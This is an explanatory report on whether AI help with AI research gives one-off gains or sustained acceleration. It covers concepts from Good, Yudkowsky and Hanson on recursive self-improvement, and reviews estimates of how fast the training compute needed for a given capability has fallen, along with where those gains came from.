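# Self-improvement speedups in AI research: constant-factor gains or sustained acceleration

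## What counts as a speedup, and when it is only a constant factor

For most of the field's history, people did all AI research, but AI systems now do part of it. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes this change among the company's staff. From 2023 they copied short snippets of code from chatbots, from 2025 AI agents wrote whole files, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents. A better AI system can therefore help produce the next one, which may help even more. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this loop speeds up progress. It might add only a fixed amount, or each improvement might speed up the next, so that progress keeps getting faster.

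### The work and its measures

Most current AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running the network on data and correcting it. To improve on an existing model, a researcher comes up with an idea, such as a different network design or a better mix of data, codes it, and tests it in small experiments. The ideas that work go into a large final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Together, the experiments use far more computing power than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that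 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It doubles when the compute needed halves, whether the saving comes from better algorithms or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times more training compute than before and three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute, and can train a model that would have taken twelve times the training compute with the old methods.

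Capability is harder to quantify. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model. Cunningham and colleagues use it in their calculations, though they concede that it has flaws. With any such score, whether AI progress is "accelerating" can depend on the choice of scale, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates with chess. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly even rate, so their progress is linear on the Elo scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, one that gives the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to interpret, because halving the compute needed is a physical saving. However, it compares the compute needed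 to reach the same capability, so it leaves out much of the value of reaching new ones.

Elasticity, a concept from economics, connects these quantities. It is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If 1% more research effort brings 0.5% more improvement, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it stays at that value, doubling the effort multiplies the output by the square root of two, about 1.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so one very low elasticity can be enough to make the whole loop weak. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.8%, the loop from efficiency back to new improvements has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

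### Three outcomes

Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, which is close to several estimates for recent years. Over two years it grows 9-fold. Help from AI could change this growth in three ways that people often confuse.

AI might produce a one-off gain, which raises efficiency by a fixed factor before progress returns to its old rate. If efficiency normally triples each year and AI finds changes that cut the compute needed to a quarter, efficiency after two years is 4 × 9 = 36 times its starting level. A fourfold gain normally takes log 4 / log 3 = 1.26 years, so the changes put the developer about 15 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Ten years later, it is still about 15 months ahead.

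AI might instead raise the pace of progress permanently. The pace multiplier is how many times faster overall AI progress runs than it did, or would, without AI help. With a multiplier of 2, each calendar year brings two years of normal progress, so efficiency grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. The developer's lead over the normal pace grows by one year every calendar year for as long as the higher pace lasts.

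The phrase "constant factor" is misleading because it fits both cases. The factor of 4 multiplies the level of efficiency once, while the factor of 2 multiplies the rate at which efficiency grows, so the growth factor over any period is the square of the normal one. In this example, the faster growth overtakes the one-time gain after about 15 months.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI's own contribution keeps making progress faster, with no growth in human labour or computing power. For example, the first tripling of efficiency might take 12 months, and each later tripling 20% less time than the one before.

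| Growth in efficiency since the start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| One-off gain of 4 at the start | 12 | 36 | 108 | 324 |
| Pace doubled from the start | 9 | 81 | 729 | 6,561 |
| Each tripling takes 20% less time | 3 | 13 | 92 | about 2,800 |

The accelerating path overtakes the one-off gain only after three years, and the doubled pace only in the fifth. The size of an early speedup is therefore poor evidence for or against acceleration. To identify acceleration, we need to know whether the pace is still rising, and why.

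The condition about labour and computing power helps identify why progress sped up. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew around two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the companies also bought more chips. More staff and chips can speed up progress on their own, but that acceleration would end when hiring and chip purchases slowed.

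Taken literally, the last row of the table reaches infinity after exactly five years, because 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on add up to 60. Nobody expects this to happen, since the twentieth tripling would have to take about five days, and designing, training and testing a model takes some minimum time. Forethought's analysis shows that if each cycle of improvement has a minimum length, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. For them, self-sustaining acceleration requires only that growth speeds up, perhaps for a limited period before some bottleneck ends it.

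### Good's explosion and the compiler that stops

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that AI would accelerate its own development. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

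Good's premises do not support his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They establish that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better, how long the work takes, or whether the next improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as computing power, limits progress.

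A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler also rearranges the result so that it runs faster. If an optimising compiler is written in its own language, a programmer can run it on its own code to produce a faster copy. Running that copy on the code again yields the same program, because the added speed doesn't give the compiler any new kind of optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", discussed this case in a series of essays in 2008. He also considered a more favourable case, in which the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation it knows, so a faster copy gets further. If the first pass makes this compiler 20% faster and each later pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels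 off at 25%, which is a constant-factor speedup of 1.25 even though each improvement helps produce the next.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the simple compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays him $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his income then stays at $100,500 a year. If he had instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the sum would have grown by 4% a year, compounding. A one-off improvement to a tool can also multiply the pace of the work people do with it, just as one bond permanently raises the rate at which its owner accumulates money. That higher pace will last only if the work does not get harder as it advances.

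Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to tell a strong loop from a weak one, which was to improve the output from outside and see how the rate of progress changes. He imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the technology. Chips at the time doubled in power about every 18 months, and he thought the better computers would shorten this to perhaps 17 months. One commenter objected that engineers need powerful computers to simulate new chips, and Yudkowsky admitted that his figure was a guess made without inside knowledge of Intel. He then changed the scenario so that the researchers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead would make them think 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 times as fast, and progress would also be 64 times as fast.

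Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would differ from earlier tools mainly because it could improve its own methods of thinking. A computer helps an engineer with a small part of the job, but such an AI would improve the thing that does the whole job. He found faster thinking less interesting than better thinking, because a better-designed mind can solve problems that a worse one could not solve in any amount of time. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his essay of 1 December 2008, concluded that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself, and that progress at anything like a human scale was extremely unlikely.

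In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration, and that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, writing that most AIs would not take off and that a loop whose output is flat or bounded can stay stuck for a very long time. Later economic models support half of Yudkowsky's conclusion. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues build on, a loop sustains steady exponential growth only if its strength is exactly right, so in the long run growth tends either to fade or to accelerate. But if the loop is only slightly too weak or too strong, that change is slow and could look like steady progress for years. The middle ground that Yudkowsky considered improbable may therefore be wide enough to matter in practice.

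His thought experiment applies to present-day AI better than his forecast does. The question is how much faster researchers would find improvements if they had a much more capable model but the same knowledge and computing power. The answer is the elasticity of algorithmic progress to AI capability, which a METR note on the economists' work calls the most uncertain relationship in the model. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff are among the economists' co-authors.

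### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

Public debate mostly calls all of this recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term people use to mean very different things. METR's note sorts recent uses by how strict they are. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic requires that the AI work without people.

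By mid-2026, recursive self-improvement (RSI) had begun under one definition but not under another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, "a process known as recursive self-improvement". In June, Anthropic defined the term as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and wrote "We are not there yet". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more productive and the gains compound. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists both alongside dozens of related terms, most of which only their inventors ever used. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a permissive definition that includes even cases where people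 still do almost all the work, or where the gains quickly fizzle out.

Definitions based on full automation can lead readers to assume that acceleration follows once AI does all the research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats the initial jump in speed when AI replaces human researchers and any later acceleration as separate questions. A company could replace all its researchers with AI systems and make progress five times as fast, then see the pace hold steady or fall as good ideas ran out. That would be a pace multiplier of 5, perhaps a temporary one. Cunningham and colleagues avoid "RSI" as a technical term and ask whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. For the same reason, this report uses "one-off gain", "pace multiplier" and "self-sustaining acceleration" instead of "RSI" from here on.

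## How fast the computing cost of training has fallen

The examples above assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a rounded figure based on thin evidence. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI. Including their margins of error, the estimates imply that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 1.1 and 300 each year. The true rate matters because a pace multiplier has to be applied to a normal pace, and because economists compare this rate with the growth of research effort to judge whether each improvement is enough to bring about the next.

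### From a total fall to a yearly rate

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, now takes far less training to reach. Cunningham and colleagues put the fall between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700. If efficiency grew by the same factor in each of those seven years, seven such factors multiplied together must give 700, so the yearly factor is the seventh root:

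700<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 2.5

The same calculation in logarithms gives ln 700 / 7 ≈ 0.94 "log points" a year. Economists like this unit because yearly rates add instead of multiplying. Dividing ln 2 by 0.94 gives a halving time of about nine months. Cunningham and colleagues report the 700-fold fall as a fall in training time, which equals the fall in compute only if the hardware stays the same.

Modest differences between yearly rates compound into large ones within a few years. Over five years, efficiency rises about 100-fold if it grows 2.5-fold a year, and 100,000-fold if it grows 10-fold a year.

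### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

The most direct way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of capability and track the minimum compute needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 for the performance of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition program of 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recounts that they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and worked out how much compute each design needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. Because Hernandez and Brown ran the models themselves, they did not have to guess how much compute other researchers had used.

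Repeating this with a decade of large language models would cost more than most outside researchers can spend, so they use models that companies have already released. For each model, they need a release date, a capability score and an estimate of training compute. Within a narrow band of scores, they keep the first model released and each later one that used less compute than any before it. They then plot the training compute of these models on a logarithmic scale against release date. The points form a falling line, and its slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

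In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly fall in the computing needed for training at ten bands of capability. The median fall was about 10-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Each band held between 6 and 12 models, and a trend line could be fitted to as few as three. The bands also overlapped, so the same models appeared in several of them and the ten results are not independent.

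With so few data points, one pair of models can badly distort an estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after the company xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold reduction as a month of progress would imply a reduction of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million-fold, per year. The gap instead reflects a difference in efficiency between two companies' models.

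The estimated rate of decline also depends on how the rates for different capability levels are averaged. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, combines Epoch AI's compute figures with a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis. It estimates "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some model has reached it. The median rate across capability levels is 16-fold a year, while a mean weighted by the author's confidence in each level is 60-fold. The author expected a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

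### Fitting one curve to many models

A statistical model can use all the data at once, including models that never held a record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on standard collections of text was known. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

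L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to data. A larger β means that extra text helps more.

Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the release date. A 2020 model with a billion adjustable numbers might count as a 2015 model with several billion. They estimated the speed of progress from the growth rates that best fit the 231 models. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective N and D add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues credit better algorithms or data with any improvement that the release date explains but the size of the model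 and dataset does not.

The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months by this method, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which most later writers round to 3. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues cautioned that nothing in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

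They also checked whether the pace had changed by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and fitting separate rates before and after. The estimated rate was higher after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 split, and their data could not have revealed a small change. This is weak evidence against a large acceleration before 2023, a period when AI did little of the research.

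The yearly figure doesn't seem to depend much on the exact form of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. A later refit with updated data left the central rate at about 3-fold a year but widened its interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. A harder problem is that developers adopted better methods and bought more compute at the same time, so the data contain little information about which of the two produced the result.

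### When developers differ in skill

The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of Cunningham's paper, challenged this assumption a year later in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Whitfill pointed out that some laboratories have better methods than others and choose the size of their training runs knowing how good their methods are. The result depends on whether laboratories with better methods choose larger or smaller runs.

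The rate of progress is the yearly improvement at fixed data divided by the benefit of extra data. If the developers with the best methods also use the largest datasets, the fit will overestimate the benefit of extra data, because some of their good results come from the methods, and the rate will come out too low. A company with much better methods might instead beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for more. The fit will then underestimate the benefit of extra data, and the rate will come out too high.

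Whitfill thought the second error plausible because two estimates of β disagree. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale gave about 0.37, whereas the fit to historical models gave about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the 2024 paper overstates the rate of progress, measured in log points, by a factor of about nine. The true rate would then be about 1.1-fold a year (0.11 log points) rather than 2.7-fold (0.99 log points).

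That would leave almost no progress to explain, but the argument is uncertain. The discrepancy concerns only the data term, and Whitfill called the factor of nine a first-pass figure, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the range of model sizes in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates and a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit estimated 93% when better methods went with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with larger ones (+0.5). The bias can therefore be large in either direction, and nobody knows which direction it takes in the real data. In his review, Ho nonetheless concedes that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

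One remedy is to measure the differences between developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted an equation to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. The equation has terms for training compute, each of three release periods, and each major developer. The period terms capture progress that all developers share, which came to 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

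Differences between developers were much larger, with some using compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Models from the same developer could differ 41-fold after adjustment for size and date. Assuming one software level for the whole field was therefore a serious error, but dropping that assumption gives a rate close to the old one and far from 1.1-fold. This doesn't settle Whitfill's objection, because a developer whose methods improve faster than the field's may also change its use of compute, and a fixed term per developer doesn't capture that.

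In the same 809 models, the result of the fixed-capability method depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. The least compute used to reach a score of 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. A model may set the record for least compute because of shared progress, its developer's skill or its own unusual efficiency, and the method counts all three as progress over time.

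### Estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss on old text collections says little about whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, written by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method behind the ECI and used the resulting scores to estimate efficiency. On its scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Its equation is simpler than the earlier one:

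C = k ln F + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. The constant k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e<sup>Δb/k</sup> times less compute.

The researchers found k by comparing large and small models within the same family. The developer used the same method throughout each family, so differences in method cannot distort the comparison, which avoids much of Whitfill's problem. But they had only three suitable families, each with four models and all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

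Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated rate. With Δb held at 0.3, the k for LLaMA 2 (0.20) gives 4.5-fold a year, and the k for LLaMA 3.1 (0.12) gives 12-fold. The published rates for the two families are even further apart, at 4-fold and 20-fold, because the estimate of Δb also changes with k.

The researchers also estimated k from every model with a compute figure. They calculated each rate twice, once for the most capable models of their time and once for those that used compute most efficiently.

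| Source of k | Yearly fall, most capable models | Yearly fall, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|
| Three model families | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| All models with compute estimates | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5-fold (2.6 to 4.8) |

The intervals in the bottom row are narrower, but they account only for random scatter. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. That makes k too large and the rate too low, as the researchers acknowledge. When they instead fitted compute and release date together by ordinary least squares, they got 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Estimates from the same dataset therefore range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year depending on the method, and the data can't be used to determine which method is right.

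### Hidden compute, post-training and tuned benchmarks

All these methods require data on how much compute each model used, which leading companies now rarely disclose. Cunningham and colleagues call the figures for models since 2024 uncertain and list training compute for recent models among the data that companies should publish. Errors in these figures make progress look faster than it is in two ways. A method that looks for the model that used the least compute in each band will tend to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. In a fitted curve, random errors in compute weaken its apparent link with capability, which lowers k and raises the rate.

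Even an accurate figure for a model's training compute can leave out compute the model depended on. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual count omits the compute used to train the large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. *Rosetta Stone* excluded known distilled models from its main estimate, and including them lowered the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold. Companies do not always disclose distillation, though, so some distilled models may have stayed in the sample.

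The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions or to reason through problems step by step, and where companies have recently made large gains. An Epoch AI analysis found that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic once informally put post-training progress at 3-fold a year, without giving its reasoning. If that were right and the gains from the two stages multiplied, 3-fold a year from each would make 9-fold a year in total.

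Benchmark scores reflect post-training, but compute figures often leave out the compute used for it. This error works in the opposite direction, because a company that moves compute from pre-training to post-training will seem to have become more efficient. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Part of their advantage therefore comes from moving compute from training to use, and a comparison of training compute alone counts that shift as an efficiency gain.

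Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores without an equal rise in general ability. To test for this, the *Rosetta Stone* paper sorts recent benchmarks by whether a leading company had ever publicised a score on them, then estimates every model's capability separately from each group. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, a gap that chance could explain. The gap equals less than three months of progress at the frontier, but with k at 0.168 it would look like a twofold saving in compute. If only the newer models had benefited from such tuning, an annual rate measured over two years would be about 1.4 times too high.

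Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. On a set of hard competition problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Such gains can reflect real improvement in mathematics but still be a poor guide to the compute needed for capability in general.

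### Best guesses and newer estimates

In February 2026, Ho guessed that efficiency rises about 10-fold a year when all training compute is counted, including post-training. His 80% range was 2-fold to 50-fold. He trusts "several times per year" more than any single number because it is consistent with the results of different methods. He also cites a comparison that doesn't require fitting a curve to dozens of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and did far better on a broad knowledge test. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other OpenAI models of known size implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

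The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the MIRI and *Rosetta Stone* estimates both rely on Epoch AI's compute figures and would share any error in them. People inside AI companies have better data but publish little of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026. A rate near 3-fold a year is reasonable for pre-training on the evidence so far. Ho's 10-fold figure is a judgement about all of training, and no one has measured post-training well enough to check it.

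Later work has mostly reused these numbers. The four newer items in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject that runs to September 2026, deal with other questions. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold from earlier studies. It shows why this matters in practice, since a legal limit on training compute becomes less effective as dangerous models need less compute to train.

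The most recent figure is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, in which the economist Tadepalli (2026) combined older estimates to get 2.5-fold a year (0.92 log points), with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He wanted to know how fast the computing needed to run a model falls, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can operate on its chips. He therefore gave half the weight to an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, based on falling prices for the use of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. He split the other half equally among the 2024 language-model estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and a much lower figure of 1.1-fold a year.

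That low figure counts only improvements that save the same proportion of compute at every scale. It comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose experiments suggest that most of the measured gains grow with the size of the training run. If so, even a perfect dataset would not yield a single rate. Ho had already raised this problem in an essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). Progress between 2020 and 2024 can be measured by how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less compute 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. Both measures are correct, but when gains grow with scale, the first gives a larger number, perhaps many times larger.

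## Where the efficiency gains came from

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had risen 10-fold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms are not very different. Perhaps a few changes in method produced larger gains as developers bought more computing power, or perhaps most of the improvement came from better data. The explanation matters for automating AI research because AI systems could try many more ideas than human researchers do, but they could not make a training run larger without more chips.

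### Small changes, tested one at a time

The compute-equivalent gain of a change in method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured such gains by experiment to find the sources of the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues had inferred from historical models. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and ran ablations, in which they replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model, and recorded how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

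Every gain was less than 2-fold. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. Switching from an older optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, to the standard one gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way to encode word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

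These gains do not multiply, either. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33-fold difference, where multiplying the results of separate tests predicts 3.55-fold. They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers commonly used before 2017, and found a 7.9-fold gain, where multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. They compare reverting one component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Such a test therefore exaggerates what the new component contributed. Similarly, if AI finds ten improvements that each give a 1.2-fold gain when tested separately, multiplying them predicts about 6-fold, but the combined gain could be much smaller.

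Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature for three improvements they could not test well: mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each word (2-fold), better data (3-fold), and better ways of splitting text into units (1.6-fold). The product of these three estimates and 7.9 is about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### Two changes that gained with scale

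Most of the missing factor appears when the experiments are repeated at different sizes. A scale-dependent improvement is a change in method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which nearly all current language models use, seems to be one. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones.

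Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. To each family they fitted a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. A larger α means extra compute helps more. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C<sup>0.067/0.093</sup>, or about C<sup>0.72</sup>. The gap between them grows as C<sup>0.28</sup>, so it nearly doubles each time compute rises 10-fold. In the fitted curves, it widened from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

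The smaller changes showed no such pattern. A Transformer with four components reverted to older versions had an α of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer, and changing the optimiser hardly affected the slope.

Developers also corrected a mistake about how to use additional compute. With a fixed amount of compute, they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended increasing model size much faster than dataset size. Under their rule, a developer with 10 times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how they demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter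 model. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which DeepMind had trained with the same compute on a quarter of the text.

The mistake wasted a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, which gives about 1.2-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 18-fold at 10<sup>24</sup>. The formula assumes that developers followed the earlier rule and then switched, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that nobody caught the error for two years partly because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

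Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. The gains multiply in this reconstruction, so the researchers used logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total. The Transformer's share, for example, is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
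|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which could be due to better data, inventions they did not test, or errors in the slopes. For a training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, they estimate that inventions from the same period may have improved efficiency only 20-fold. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have produced a larger gain, about 32-fold in ten years.

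There may be more than two large changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues had counted as a fixed 2-fold gain. One study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

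Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes many more inventions. He wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of 2-fold and occasionally of 10-fold. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, probably come to less than 10-fold in total, or about 30% a year. He suspects that companies count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, for example, problems connecting them might cut the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but compared with the year before, only the amount of compute has grown. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his explanation is a guess about records that no company has published.

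### Progress without new inventions

If an improvement's gain grows with compute, measured efficiency can keep rising without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same design but are trained with steadily more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind at larger scales, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2-fold.

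Some of the yearly progress in the historical estimates may therefore be a by-product of larger training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, efficiency rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the Transformer. If AI doubled the rate of invention, it would speed up only the part of progress that depends on invention.

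Compute also had the larger role at the frontier in a study of 809 released models by Mertens and colleagues. Scale alone explained 80 to 90% of performance there, while methods mattered more for models further behind, according to MIT FutureTech's summary of the study, *3 Questions* (2026).

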